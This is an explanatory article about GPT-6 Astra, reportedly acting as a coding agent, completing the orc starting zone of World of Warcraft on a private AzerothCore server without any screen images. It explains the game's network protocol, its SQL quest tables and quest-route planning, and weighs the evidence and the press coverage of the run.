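# GPT-6 Astra's run through the orc starting zone of World of Warcraft

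## What was done, and how it is known

World of Warcraft is an online role-playing game that Blizzard Entertainment launched in 2004. In early October 2026, a software developer reported that GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, had played an orc character through all of the Valley of Trials, the zone where new orcs begin. The developer gave the model one prompt. According to the developer, the orc finished every quest in the zone in 40 minutes and never died, and the model received no rendered frames, the images of the game world that a player sees on screen.

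Shane Downing covered the run on 3 October in Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, and at least two of the articles that followed in other languages cite that one as their source. (The "ChatGPT" in the headline is a slip. ChatGPT is OpenAI's chat product; the model's name is GPT-6 Astra.)

### The game and its servers

A World of Warcraft player controls one character in a large world shared with many other players. The character starts at level 1 and gains levels by earning experience points, mostly from killing creatures and completing quests. A quest is a task such as killing a number of boars or fetching something from a cave. The player accepts it from a computer-controlled character (a non-player character, or NPC), completes it, and reports to the same NPC or a different one for experience, money and sometimes equipment. Quests often come in chains, where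 each quest becomes available only after the player hands in the previous one.

In between, the player collects items from dead creatures. Most are junk to sell to vendors, but a few are better than what the character is wearing. Trainers teach new combat abilities for a fee. A character dies when its health runs out, but this is mostly a delay, since the player runs back to the body as a ghost and carries on.

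The Valley of Trials is the easiest part of the game for an orc. Blizzard's *New Player Guide* assigns it to levels 1 to 5, but the guide describes the zone after a later change of leadership in the game's story, so the quests it lists may differ from those in this run. *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村* (克雷西, 2026), a very enthusiastic article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, still acknowledges that the monsters there are not hard.

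The game runs as two programs, a server and a client. The server tracks where every creature stands, how much health it has, and which quests each character has finished. The client runs on the player's machine, draws the world and sends the player's actions to the server. The two exchange messages over a network, and the server cannot detect whether a human is looking at the client's picture. The client does not have to be Blizzard's. *WoWee* (2026) describes a replacement that Kelsi Davis wrote from scratch, with its own graphics, which can log in to several kinds of unofficial server.

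An unofficial or "private" server is run by somebody other than Blizzard, with software that imitates Blizzard's. The run used AzerothCore, an open-source program whose developers set out to recreate the game as it stood at patch 3.3.5a, the last build of the Wrath of the Lich King expansion, which dates from 2010. Setting up such a server is hobbyist work. The makers of The Lab, a desktop program that installs AzerothCore in a few clicks, estimate that installation otherwise takes a weekend of terminal commands. Users must supply their own copy of the game client. *Ten serwer World of Warcraft wymknął się wszelkim schematom* (Piwoński, 2026), an article about a fan server whose 1,800 "players" were bots, described Blizzard as unyielding towards private servers.

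Bots on private servers were not new by October. The Lab will fill a server with them, using a ready-made add-on with behaviour written by human programmers. The developer of agent-wow deliberately left that add-on out.

### The setup

The client in this run was agent-wow, an open-source program that connects an AI agent to an AzerothCore server. It contains no code for walking, fighting or talking to NPCs. Instead, it provides a module system, and the agent has to write the modules it needs to do these things. According to 克雷西, the developer thinks this design made agent-wow at least an order of magnitude simpler.

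OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about a month before the run. Much of the launch material concerned its use of ordinary software. OpenAI billed it as the best model in the world for computer use and told businesses that it could work through the applications people use every day, including those that offer no interface for other programs. The Warcraft run did not use this ability. The agent had no screenshots, mouse or keyboard, and relied instead on writing and running code.

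A language model only produces text, so something else has to execute its commands and return the results. In this run, Codex did this. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which lets the model read files and write and run programs. The software around a model is called a harness, which Fortune (2026) described at the launch as a set of tools that help the model complete a task. A fuller definition would also include the model's memory, the form in which it receives information and the rules for when it gets a turn.

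The software around a model can greatly affect its results. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports two very different scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests reasoning in situations a model has not met before. The model scored 62.7% in a standard harness that lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. The run through the Valley of Trials is likewise a result of the model, Codex and agent-wow together, plus the tools that the agent added as it went.

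*GPT-6 Astra прошел стартовую зону World of Warcraft* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, paraphrases the short prompt as a single instruction to create an orc character and complete all the quests in the starting zone. The developer set the model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before acting, to "extra high", one step below the maximum. The game ran on a local AzerothCore server, and agent-wow does not connect to Blizzard's live servers.

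The human typed only one prompt, but the model also had written guidance available. The agent-wow project comes with workspace instructions for any agent that works in its folders, and Tom's Hardware found that these list AzerothCore's source code among the resources an agent may use. The developer has not said whether the agent consulted that code during the run.

The agent was "blind" only in the sense that it had no images. Instead of seeing a boar trot closer, it received a message with numbers for the boar's position and movement. It could also read in the server's own files where a quest creature appears, which a person would have to look up or discover by chance. The iXBT article points out that ordinary players have no access to this internal data, which limits what the run can show as a test of game-playing. In an earlier run, the same model finished the puzzle game Portal in about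 24 hours, working from screenshots and a readout of the player's position. As far as the coverage shows, it had nothing like a database of the solutions in that run.

### What the agent built and did

The agent wrote a module that collects 28 types of server message and keeps them in memory. It wrote a Python script that repeatedly checks those messages, works out the current state of the world from them, and acts by sending messages back. It searched AzerothCore's SQL files, from which the server builds its database, for the places where quests start and end and where creatures appear. It also wrote a C++ program that finds a walkable route between two points on the map, using AzerothCore's navigation mesh (a map of the ground that a character can cross) and Detour, an open-source route-finding library.

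Astra used these tools to follow the quest chains in their required order, sell junk and put on better equipment when it found some. In a few places it exploited faults in the map, where barriers that should have stopped the orc were apparently missing. Before entering the last cave in the zone, it learned new abilities from a trainer and picked up both of the cave's quests so that it could do them in one trip. The run ended in Sen'jin Village, outside the valley.

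The press accounts present the work in this order, which is sensible, but none of them gives times for the individual steps. For example, the agent may well have written the route finder after its first failed attempt to walk somewhere.

### The evidence

Nearly everything above comes from one person, the developer, who published a write-up, "GPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft for the first time with agent-wow", reportedly dated 2 October 2026, along with a YouTube video and the project's code on GitHub. Tom's Hardware covered the run on 3 October, and QbitAI and iXBT did so on 4 October.

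The three kinds of material support different claims. The code is the strongest evidence because anyone can inspect it, and Tom's Hardware did, counting the 28 message types itself. The video can be used to check the route and the fights. The claims about the single prompt, the 40 minutes and the absence of human help depend mainly on the developer's word. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since the zone is easy, current models routinely write tools of this kind, and the developer volunteered the awkward detail about the map faults. Still, AzerothCore stores each character's finished quests in its database, and an export of that record would quickly settle the claim about "every quest", but none of the press accounts mentions one.

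Some details added in the retellings are wrong or unsupported. Tom's Hardware gives the reasoning effort as "extra high". РБК-Україна's *Написав свій код для гри* and Такое кино's *ИИ GPT-6 Astra успешно играет в World of Warcraft* both cite Tom's Hardware, but the first gives "high" and the second "maximum". РБК-Україна also includes the valley's name in its quotation of the prompt, while the iXBT version lacks the name. It attributes to the developers a warning that nobody should treat the run as a standard test in a copy of the commercial game. Tom's Hardware quotes no such warning, but the iXBT article includes a very similar one as the site's own comment. The developer spoke of the agent exploiting map bugs, but Такое кино says it worked around errors in the map, which is nearly the opposite.

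克雷西 goes further than the other accounts, saying that the agent never got stuck, lost its way or attacked something it should have left alone, and that it did better than many human beginners. The developer reported "minimal complications", which allows for a few, and 克雷西 gives no figures for human beginners. The same article says the agent deduced from the quest data and the positions of NPCs that it should train before the cave and do both cave quests together. It may have, but players have been writing exactly this kind of advice about World of Warcraft for more than twenty years, and a model that has read some of it would behave the same way. The article also says that most earlier projects on GitHub got as far as moving and fighting, and that none showed a complete chain of quests. This is plausible, but the article doesn't name the projects.

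The number of attempts, the cost of the run and its full logs have not turned up in public. The write-up's title includes the words "for the first time", which could mean that this was the first attempt or only that the model had not played the game before. Forty minutes without a death would be less impressive if it came after nine failed attempts. ARC Prize reported the cost of each of its tests of the same model, $26,000 for the lower score and $19,000 for the higher, but no cost has turned up for the orc run, nor has a count of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Full logs would let an outsider see what the model tried, what went wrong and how often it had to rewrite its own tools.

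Tom's Hardware's wording leaves it unclear when the 40 minutes began. They might start at the prompt, in which case the agent wrote its message module, script and route finder and played the whole zone in that time. Or they might start when the orc first stood in the valley, with the tools already working. The video's description starts with a level 1 orc and ends in Sen'jin Village, which fits the second reading slightly better. If that reading is right, the time from prompt to finish was longer than 40 minutes, but nobody has published how much longer.

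## Reading and sending the game's network messages

When a player's screen shows a boar in front of a tent on a hillside, only the boar's data comes from the server. The tent and the hillside never change, so the game loads them from files on the player's disk. The server sends numbers describing what does change, such as which creatures are nearby, where each one is heading and how much health it has left.

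A program that reads the game's network messages doesn't need to display the game. *AzerothGhost* (2026), a tool for testing how many players an AzerothCore server can handle, logs in simulated players this way, using the same network protocol as the real client. One example in its instructions logs in a thousand.

The server also decides the outcome of nearly everything. The client sends a request to attack the boar, and the server works out whether the blow lands and how much damage it does. A modified client can't kill the boar by sending a message saying it is dead. The big exception is walking, where the client works out its own character's new position and the server accepts most of the positions it reports.

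The agent had more information about nearby creatures than a human player would. The server sends data on nearly every creature within about a hundred yards, including its exact coordinates, even if it is behind the character or on the far side of a hill. The messages don't include terrain, however, so from them alone the agent could have worked out that a boar was 30 yards to the north, but not that a cliff was in the way.

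### Logging in

A 3.3.5a session begins at the authentication server, a separate program from the world server that runs the game. The client uses a method called SRP6a to prove that it has the account's password without sending the password over the network.

The server stores a random string called the salt and a number v = gˣ mod N. N is a large prime, g is a small fixed number, x is a hash of the salt, account name and password, and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. When a client sends an account name, the server picks a secret number b and returns the salt and B = 3v + gᵇ mod N. The client picks a secret number a and returns A = gᵃ mod N. Both sides hash A and B together to get a number u.

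The client then computes (B − 3gˣ)^(a + ux) mod N, and the server computes (A · vᵘ)^b mod N. If the password was right, both expressions equal g^(b(a + ux)) mod N. The two programs now share a number that never crossed the network, and they hash it into a 40-byte session key.

Next, the client gets the address of the world server and opens a second connection. The world server sends a random number, and the client returns a hash made from that number and the session key to prove that it has just logged in. The client can then request the account's list of characters, create a new character and enter the world. *bot* (2026), the documentation for AzerothGhost's simulated player, mentions the same stages of authentication, character creation and login.

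Every message on this second connection has a header and a payload. The header gives the message's length and its opcode, a number that identifies the message's type. The payload contains the details, such as which creature moved and where it went.

After login, both sides encrypt the message headers but send the payloads unencrypted. The cipher, RC4, generates a sequence of pseudo-random bytes from a key and uses them one at a time, so the sender and receiver must stay at the same position in the sequence. If a client miscounts by a single byte, it will decrypt every later header into nonsense.

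### What agent-wow supplied

The published accounts don't specify exactly which of these steps agent-wow performed, but they give a good idea. The project's description, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, excludes "gameplay mechanics", but logging in and decrypting headers are not gameplay, so agent-wow could still have handled both. 克雷西 also writes that the agent "subscribed" to message types, which suggests that agent-wow already decrypted each header, read the opcode and passed the payload to any module that had registered for that opcode.

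If so, the agent's own work began with the payload. It had to work out what the bytes meant, keep track of the results and compose messages to send back. Creating the character may or may not have been part of that work. The prompt asked for an orc, and creating one takes a single message with a name, race, class and appearance.

This division spared the agent the login arithmetic, which is hard to get right by trial and error because a mistake produces a refusal with no hint about which step was wrong. Mistakes in reading a payload are easier to find because the program can compare the result with something it already has. For example, if a boar's position comes out on the other side of the continent, the program is using the wrong layout for the payload.

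A client may also have to handle Warden, the game's anti-cheat system. According to the article *WoWee*, the server sends the client a small program that scans the computer's memory and reports back, and Kelsi Davis's open client runs that program inside an emulated processor. AzerothCore has its own implementation of Warden, which a private server's owner can switch off. None of the coverage mentions how the developer of agent-wow dealt with Warden.

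### The 28 message types

The 28 message types that the agent's module collected are a small part of the protocol. AzerothCore lists roughly 1,300 opcodes, although these cover both directions and include many that a new orc would never trigger, such as those for guild banks and arena teams.

According to 克雷西, all 28 have names starting with SMSG, for "server message". 克雷西 sorts them into world updates, creature movement, quest triggers, combat values and auras. An aura is a temporary effect on a character, such as a poison or a strength bonus. *GPT-6 Astra пройшла стартову локацію World of Warcraft*, an article on the Ukrainian site GSMinfo, also lists loot among what the agent tracked.

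The press accounts don't print the full list of the agent's 28 messages, but the protocol usually offers only one or two ways to get a given piece of information, so it's possible to say which messages a program would need for each purpose. The names and numbers below come from version 3.3.5a of the protocol, and some of the messages the agent used may have been different.

| Purpose | Messages that serve it | Main contents |
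|---|---|---|
| Nearby creatures and health | `SMSG_UPDATE_OBJECT` (0x0A9), `SMSG_COMPRESSED_UPDATE_OBJECT` (0x1F6), `SMSG_DESTROY_OBJECT` (0x0AA) | Objects that appear, change or vanish, with their health and level |
| Creature movement | `SMSG_MONSTER_MOVE` (0x0DD) | Where a creature is, where it is going and how long it will take |
| Combat | `SMSG_ATTACKSTART` (0x143), `SMSG_ATTACKERSTATEUPDATE` (0x14A) | Who is attacking whom, and the result of each blow |
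| Auras | `SMSG_AURA_UPDATE` (0x496) | Effects that begin or end |
| Loot | `SMSG_LOOT_RESPONSE` (0x160), `SMSG_ITEM_PUSH_RESULT` (0x166) | What a body contains, and what has arrived in the character's bags |
| Quest progress | `SMSG_QUESTUPDATE_ADD_KILL` (0x199), `SMSG_QUESTUPDATE_COMPLETE` (0x198) | The number of kills so far, and completed objectives |

The message in the first row carries most of the information. Every creature, character and item has a long list of numbered fields. For creatures, field 24 is current health and field 32 is maximum health. When a creature first comes into range, the server sends its position and all its nonzero fields. After that it sends only the fields that change. If a boar drops from 42 health to 33, the update contains the boar's ID, a set of bits marking field 24 as changed, and the number 33.

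The Python script had to combine these messages into a running record of what was where, because the newest message about a boar might contain only its health. According to *GPT-6 Astra прошел стартовую зону World of Warcraft*, this gave the agent its own location, information about the characters and enemies around it, possible targets and the state of its quests.

Many of the numbers mean little without a lookup table. For example, the server identifies a creature's allegiance by a faction number, and the client needs a table from the game's files to determine whether that faction is hostile to orcs. Davis's client, *WoWee*, uses one of these files to identify enemies. Messages about a boar contain a type number, 3098, instead of a name, so the client requests the name from the server or uses a saved copy. The agent could also find such names in AzerothCore's SQL files.

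The same model did something comparable on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar environments into compact symbolic models. It wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand. ARC-AGI-3 was harder in one way, because the model had to discover what mattered by trial and error. In the Warcraft run, Blizzard's programmers had already decided this when they designed the messages, so the agent could start with separate values for health, position and quest progress.

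### A boar walks ten yards

The movement message for an approaching boar never includes its health, which arrives in the object updates. It also doesn't state a speed, and it gives a heading only in special cases. This differs from 克雷西's description, in which the message contains all three along with the boar's coordinates.

AzerothCore's source code shows what `SMSG_MONSTER_MOVE` does contain. The numbers in this example are invented, but the layout is the real one.

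| Field | Bytes | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creature's ID | 7 | Type 3098, individual 1234 | Which boar is moving |
| Flag | 1 | 0 | Normally zero |
| Current position | 12 | −600, −4300, 40 | x, y and height, in yards |
| Movement number | 4 | 57 | Distinguishes this movement from earlier ones |
| Facing type | 1 | 0 | The boar faces the way it walks |
| Options | 4 | 0 | Special cases such as flying |
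| Duration | 4 | 4000 | Milliseconds until arrival |
| Number of points | 4 | 1 | A straight line with one endpoint |
| Destination | 12 | −592, −4294, 40 | Where the boar will stop |

The payload is 49 bytes long. The opcode takes two more, so the length in the header is 51. The payload has no field labels, so a program needs the layout in advance and has to count bytes to find each field.

The full ID is eight bytes long, but the server leaves out any zero bytes and puts one byte in front to mark which ones remain. This boar's ID has two zero bytes, so it shrinks to seven bytes including the marker. A different boar's ID might take six or eight, which would change where every later field starts.

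The server sends this message once, when the boar sets off, and then usually sends nothing more about its position until something changes. The client has to calculate the boar's position in the meantime. The boar is moving 8 yards along the x axis and 6 along the y axis, which is 10 yards in a straight line. The walk takes 4 seconds, so its speed is 2.5 yards per second. After 1.5 seconds it has covered 37.5% of the distance, which puts it at x = −600 + 0.375 × 8 = −597 and y = −4300 + 0.375 × 6 = −4297.75.

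An ordinary client does this calculation for every frame it draws. The agent's script would have needed it only to choose or approach a target. A simpler program could treat the boar as being at its destination as soon as the message arrived. This would usually be good enough in a starting zone, where boars wander slowly and don't go far. The method the script used is not in any of the accounts.

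If the orc attacks, the boar stops walking and runs at the orc. The server then sends a new movement message with a new number, which replaces the old one. The facing type is now 3, for "face a target", and the message has eight extra bytes for the target's ID. A parser tested only on wandering boars could therefore fail when one charges.

### Sending an attack

Sending commands is simpler than reading the state of the game world, because most commands are short. To start attacking the boar, the script sends `CMSG_ATTACKSWING` (opcode 0x141; the C stands for "client"). The payload is just the boar's ID, this time in the full eight bytes. With the header, the message is 14 bytes long.

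The server checks that the target exists and that the orc is allowed to attack it. If so, it sends `SMSG_ATTACKSTART` with the IDs of the attacker and the victim. This confirms that the orc has begun attacking, but not that it is close enough to hit anything. When the first blow is due, the server checks the distance and direction. If the boar is out of reach, the server sends `SMSG_ATTACKSWING_NOTINRANGE`. If the boar is within reach but outside a 120-degree arc in front of the orc, it sends `SMSG_ATTACKSWING_BADFACING`.

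The script then has to fix the problem itself by sending movement messages with a new position and direction until the orc is standing in the right place. The attack command doesn't move the orc to its target, although a human player already running towards the boar might hardly notice that moving and attacking are separate steps.

Once the orc can strike, the server works out the result and sends `SMSG_ATTACKERSTATEUPDATE`. The message includes the damage, say 9 points, and flags for outcomes such as a miss or a critical hit. An object update reduces the boar's health from 42 to 33. The orc keeps swinging without further commands.

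After a few more blows the boar's health reaches zero. The server sends a message about the experience points the orc has earned. If the orc has a quest to kill boars, the server also sends `SMSG_QUESTUPDATE_ADD_KILL`, with the quest's ID number, the type of creature, the number killed so far and the number required. The script could use that count instead of keeping its own tally. The script would then send one command to open the boar's body and another for each item to take.

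Most actions in the Valley of Trials follow this pattern. To sell junk, for instance, the script sends a message with the vendor's ID, the item's ID and a quantity, then checks whether the character's bags and money have changed.

### Why the developer was surprised

According to Tom's Hardware, the developer had expected the model to build something at a higher level than the network messages. In a typical game bot, a programmer first writes commands such as "move to this place" or "cast this spell", and the part that makes decisions uses only those. The agent instead worked directly with the messages. The developer wrote, "In practice, it was more than capable of working at the protocol layer."

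The distinction may be smaller than it sounds. A Python function that puts a creature's ID into `CMSG_ATTACKSWING` is already an "attack" command, and a model that had to attack dozens of creatures would have good reason to write one. 克雷西 reports that the agent did write similar code for walking, which called the route finder and then sent movement messages along the route. The developer seems to have been surprised that the agent could start playing without a complete set of such commands.

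The main advantage of working this way is flexibility. A bot with a fixed set of commands gets stuck if a quest requires using an odd item on an odd object and nobody wrote a command for that. An agent that can compose any message only has to find out which one the game uses. It also gets the server's full replies, and a message that the orc is facing the wrong way is much more useful than a generic "attack failed".

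The disadvantage is that small mistakes can have strange effects. Suppose the script always read eight bytes for an ID, even though IDs vary in length. For the boar in the example, it would start reading the coordinates one byte late. Both x, which should be −600, and y would come out as practically zero. The boar would seem to be near the centre of the continent's map, more than 4,000 yards away, and the script would probably never attack it.

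A missed message is harder to notice. The server sends each change only once, so if the script fails to process the update in which a boar's health falls to zero, its records may still show the boar as alive long after it has died. This could happen if a module keeps only the latest few messages of each type and overwrites one before the script reads it. The network is unlikely to be the cause, because the connection resends lost data automatically.

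The agent could also fail to subscribe to a message type that it needs. AzerothCore compresses object updates longer than 100 bytes and sends them under a different opcode. A module that collected only the uncompressed type would handle small changes in health correctly but would miss many of the longer updates, including those that introduce several creatures at once. A script that ignored the out-of-range message could leave the orc swinging at a boar it couldn't reach. AzerothCore sends that warning only once for each period that the orc is out of range, so the script couldn't rely on a repeat.

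There's no record of whether any of this happened. The orc survived and finished its quests, so the agent must have either avoided the serious errors or fixed them as it went. Some errors would do no harm in this zone, such as a script failing to read a kind of aura that no creature in the valley used.

### A well-documented protocol

The agent didn't have to work out the message format itself, because hobbyists have studied the protocol for many years. The *WoWee* article names the WoWDev Wiki and the server projects TrinityCore and MaNGOS as places where they have recorded their findings. The agent was also free to consult AzerothCore's source code, which is an even more direct reference because a server has to read every message a client can usefully send and write every message the client needs.

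There are also complete open-source clients to learn from. Wowser, an older one, runs in a web browser, and its code last changed in January 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. WoWee is newer and far more ambitious. It can log in, fight, trade with vendors, and accept and hand in quests on a 3.3.5a server.

Reading and sending these messages correctly takes effort even with good documentation. In February 2026, WoWee's project page still listed "protocol correctness" as a current focus, and listed chat, the results of spell casting, and transports (the game's ships and zeppelins) as areas that needed work. The agent had to handle much less, because it drew no graphics and could ignore any part of the game that didn't come up in the first few levels.

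GPT-6 Astra might have managed with less help. OpenAI tested it on SRE-Bench, which measures whether a model can work out the core logic of a compiled program without its source code, and it solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. But the Warcraft run didn't require that ability, and many of these opcodes were probably in the model's training data. A test to separate decoding from recall could renumber the opcodes on a private server, shuffle the fields, and withhold both the source code and the new layout from the agent.

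## Planning the quests from the server's data files

The server's messages only cover the orc's surroundings, so an agent at the start of the zone couldn't learn from them that its last big quest would take it into a cave more than 400 yards to the north, or which NPC would give it that quest. GPT-6 Astra got this kind of information from AzerothCore's SQL files.

AzerothCore's developers publish the contents of the game world as text files of commands in SQL, the standard language for working with databases. During installation, these commands create tables and fill them with rows. It isn't clear whether the agent searched the text directly or loaded it into a database and ran queries. The results should be nearly the same, but AzerothCore keeps corrections in separate update files, so an agent that read only the main file for a table could miss a later fix.

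### One quest in five tables

In the quest Cutting Teeth, an orc called Gornek sends the player out to kill boars. Gornek stands in the Den, the orcs' base in the valley. The quest's data sit in five tables:

| Table | Fields | Content for Cutting Teeth |
|---|---|---|
| `quest_template` | `ID`, `LogTitle`, `QuestLevel` | 788, "Cutting Teeth", level 2 |
| `quest_template` | `RequiredNpcOrGo1`, `RequiredNpcOrGoCount1` | Creature type 3098 (Mottled Boar), 8 kills |
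| `quest_template_addon` | `PrevQuestID`, `NextQuestID` | Links to earlier and later quests |
| `creature_queststarter` | `id`, `quest` | Gornek's ID, 788 |
| `creature_questender` | `id`, `quest` | Gornek's ID, 788 |
| `creature` | `id1`, `position_x`, `position_y`, `position_z` | One row for Gornek and one for each boar |

The quest's number comes from mmo4ever's *Cutting Teeth Quest*, a database page for this expansion. AzerothCore's *quest_template* documents 105 fields in the main row, but most don't matter for a quest this simple. AzerothCore's *The `creature_queststarter` table* and AzerothCore's *creature_questender* show that the tables for givers and takers have only two columns each. Quests can also start from objects such as posters, which AzerothCore's *The `gameobject_queststarter` table* covers, but every giver in the valley is a creature.

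A planner has to match these rows by their ID numbers, which database programmers call a join. This query finds out where to accept the quest:

```sql
SELECT q.LogTitle, s.id AS giver, c.position_x, c.position_y
FROM quest_template q
JOIN creature_queststarter s ON s.quest = q.ID
JOIN creature c ON c.id1 = s.id
WHERE q.ID = 788;
```

The search returns one line with the quest's title, Gornek's ID and his position. Searching `creature` for type 3098 instead gives the spawn point of every Mottled Boar, and the planner can aim for the middle of the nearest cluster. Positions are in yards, with x increasing to the north and y to the west, so a program that assumed the usual axes would send the orc the wrong way.

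Prerequisites are trickier because AzerothCore stores them in two fields. `PrevQuestID`, in *quest_template_addon*, gives the quest that a player must complete first or, if the number is negative, one that must be active. It has room for only one quest, but some quests have alternative prerequisites. For example, *Cutting Teeth* in the quest database of TrinityCore, a sister project, lists two earlier quests and requires either of them. AzerothCore handles such cases with `NextQuestID`, which is stored in the earlier quest's row and identifies the later quest. A planner that read only `PrevQuestID` would miss these links. The main table also has a `RewardNextQuest` field, which makes the NPC offer a follow-up as soon as the player hands in a quest but doesn't make the first quest a prerequisite.

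For quests that ask for items, the planner also has to search the loot tables for a creature that drops the item, because the quest's main row gives the item's ID but not where to find it. According to AzerothCore's *loot_template*, an item whose `QuestRequired` field is 1 drops only for players who already have a quest that needs it, so killing scorpids for their tails before accepting the scorpid quest would waste time. The `Chance` field helps to estimate how many kills a quest will take. If a tail dropped 80% of the time (an invented figure), ten tails would take 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 kills on average.

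In the quest Lazy Peons, the player has to wake sleeping orc labourers by hitting them with a blackjack. AzerothCore uses the same `RequiredNpcOrGo` fields for creatures to kill and creatures to use something on, and marks the second case with a separate flag. A program that ignored the flag would try to kill the peons, and the server would block the attack because they are on the orc's side. A language model can avoid this mistake more easily by reading `LogDescription`, which contains the objective in plain English.

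### The valley's quests

Two walkthroughs by players, Warcraft Wiki's *Durotar All-quest Guide* and the *WoW Newbie Quest Guide*, cover the old version of the zone. Durotar is the larger region around the valley, and the numbers in square brackets below are positions on its map, as percentages from the left and top edges.

| Quest | Giver and taker | Required first | Task and place |
|---|---|---|---|
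| Your Place In The World | Kaltunk, then Gornek | None | Walk into the Den |
| Cutting Teeth | Gornek | Your Place In The World | Kill 8 boars north of the Den |
| Class letter | Gornek, then a class trainer | Cutting Teeth | Deliver it in the Den |
| Sting of the Scorpid | Gornek | Cutting Teeth | Collect scorpid tails, north and west of the boars |
| Sarkoth | Hana'zua [40.6, 62.7] | None | Kill Sarkoth [40.5, 66.0] and take his claw |
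| Sarkoth, second part | Hana'zua, then Gornek | Sarkoth | Report to the Den |
| Galgar's Cactus Apple Surprise | Galgar | None known | Pick cactus apples north of the Den |
| Vile Familiars | Zureetha Fargaze [43, 69] | Level 2 | Kill 8 familiars (small demons) near the cave [45, 56] |
| Lazy Peons | Foreman Thazz'ril [45, 69] | None known | Wake peons on the way to the cave |
| Thazz'ril's Pick | Foreman Thazz'ril | Lazy Peons | Fetch it from the cave's middle passage |
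| Burning Blade Medallion | Zureetha Fargaze | Vile Familiars | Kill Yarrog Baneshadow [42, 52] at the end of the right-hand passage |
| Report to Sen'jin Village | Zureetha Fargaze, then Master Gadrin | Burning Blade Medallion | Walk to the village |

Players usually pick up the two quests marked "none known" after Cutting Teeth, and the database may require that order. TrinityCore's page lists 13 quests that Cutting Teeth opens. Most are probably class letters, since each combination of race and class has its own letter.

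The list also depends on the orc's class, which neither Tom's Hardware nor 克雷西 mentions. A warlock gets a different version of Vile Familiars, in which an orc called Ruzan wants six of the creatures' heads, according to WoW Classic DB's *Vile Familiars*. A shaman also gets Call of Earth, a quest for hooves from animals in the cave. Tom's Hardware writes of "both" cave quests, which suggests that the orc was not a shaman. The planner can filter out the wrong quests with `AllowableClasses`, a number with one binary digit for each class. The digit for warlocks is worth 256.

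The kill counts changed over the years. ClassicDB's *Cutting Teeth* lists ten boars for the original game, while TrinityCore and mmo4ever list eight. ClassicDB's *Vile Familiars* lists twelve familiars, but Warcraft Wiki's *Vile Familiars (Classic)* lists eight. An agent working from memory could easily recall the wrong version. The mistake would only add a few fights, but reading its server's files avoids the problem.

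Using the server's files also avoids a worse error. The developer compared reading them to researching quests on Wowhead, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that a fan site's data may not always match the server's. For example, Warcraft Wiki's *Burning Blade Medallion (Classic)* puts Zureetha at [43, 53], although the text on the same page has her outside the Den, and Warcraft Wiki's *Zureetha Fargaze* puts her at [42, 69]. One percent of the map's height is about 35 yards, so the error is about 560 yards. An agent that relied on the wrong coordinates would look for her in the enemy cave, close to Yarrog.

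The prerequisites form five separate groups:

```
Your Place In The World -> Cutting Teeth -> Sting of the Scorpid

-> Class letter
Sarkoth -> Sarkoth, second part
Vile Familiars -> Burning Blade Medallion -> Report to Sen'jin Village
Lazy Peons -> Thazz'ril's Pick
Galgar's Cactus Apple Surprise
```

To get a valid order, a planner can list every quest whose prerequisites are complete, pick one, cross it off, and repeat. This procedure is a topological sort. For a graph with this shape, the number of valid orders is 12! divided by a product with one factor for each quest. Each factor is the number of quests in the branch that starts with that quest. Your Place In The World contributes 4, Cutting Teeth and Vile Familiars 3 each, Sarkoth, Lazy Peons and Burning Blade Medallion 2 each, and the rest 1. The product is 288, so the prerequisites still allow 1,663,200 orders. Nearly all of them would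 make the orc run back and forth across the valley unnecessarily.

### A reconstructed route

The agent's own quest order is known only in outline. The following route, for an orc that is neither a warlock nor a shaman, is reconstructed from the prerequisites, the map positions and the two walkthroughs.

1. Accept Your Place In The World from Kaltunk and hand it in to Gornek. Accept Cutting Teeth.
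2. Kill eight boars north of the Den and return to Gornek.
3. Accept Sting of the Scorpid and the class letter. Deliver the letter to the trainer, then accept the quests from Galgar, Zureetha and Thazz'ril.
4. Make one loop through the valley. Pick cactus apples, kill scorpids, do Hana'zua's quest about Sarkoth, wake the peons, and finish with the familiars outside the cave.
5. Return to the Den and hand in everything. Sell junk, train, and accept both cave quests.
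6. Enter the cave. Fetch the pick from the middle passage and the medallion from the right-hand one.
7. Go back to hand in both quests, and accept Report to Sen'jin Village.
8. Walk to Sen'jin Village and report to Master Gadrin.

The run ended in Sen'jin Village, outside the valley, because the last quest of the longest chain starts in the valley but ends in the village.

The orc leaves the Den four times in this plan, for the boars, the loop, the cave and the village. Four is the minimum because a new orc has to go out and reach level 2 before accepting Zureetha's first quest, her first two quests each require a trip out and back, and the third is the walk to Sen'jin.

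Guides disagree about when to fight Sarkoth. Warcraft Wiki's guide sends the player to him straight after the boars, which makes good use of that trip. The *WoW Newbie Quest Guide* leaves him until the scorpid trip and notes that he is level 4 and aggressive. The reconstruction follows the more cautious order, because an orc that has only killed a few boars is probably level 2, and dying would take more time than the detour.

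Grouping quests matters most for the cave. Its entrance is about 470 yards from Zureetha in a straight line, and a character runs 7 yards per second, so making a separate trip for the second cave quest would add at least 134 seconds of running, plus the walk inside and fights with any creatures that had reappeared. The orc could shorten the way home with its hearthstone, an item that teleports a character to its home base. Warcraft Wiki's guide recommends this, but the coverage doesn't mention whether the agent did it.

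A program could group the quests by taking the target positions for all the open ones, merging those that lie close together and trying every order of visiting the resulting stops. Five stops have only 120 possible orders. But a language model could also write a sensible list from the coordinates, and none of the accounts includes a planning program among the tools the agent built.

克雷西 writes that the agent returned to the NPC after each quest and then took the next one. If this is literally true, the agent grouped quests much less than in the reconstruction, and the two cave quests were an exception. But the remark may just be a loose description of how quests work. Writing down the quest order from the video could settle this.

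### What only the live messages could show

The files describe the world as it is when the server starts, before anyone has killed or moved anything. For each creature, AzerothCore records a spawn point, the number of seconds until it comes back after dying, and how far it may wander. A boar with a wander distance of 5 will be within five yards of its spawn point if nothing has disturbed it. According to the documentation, the `curhealth` column is always 1, so it doesn't show a creature's current health. A spawn point can list up to three types of creature, so the file doesn't always determine which one will be there.

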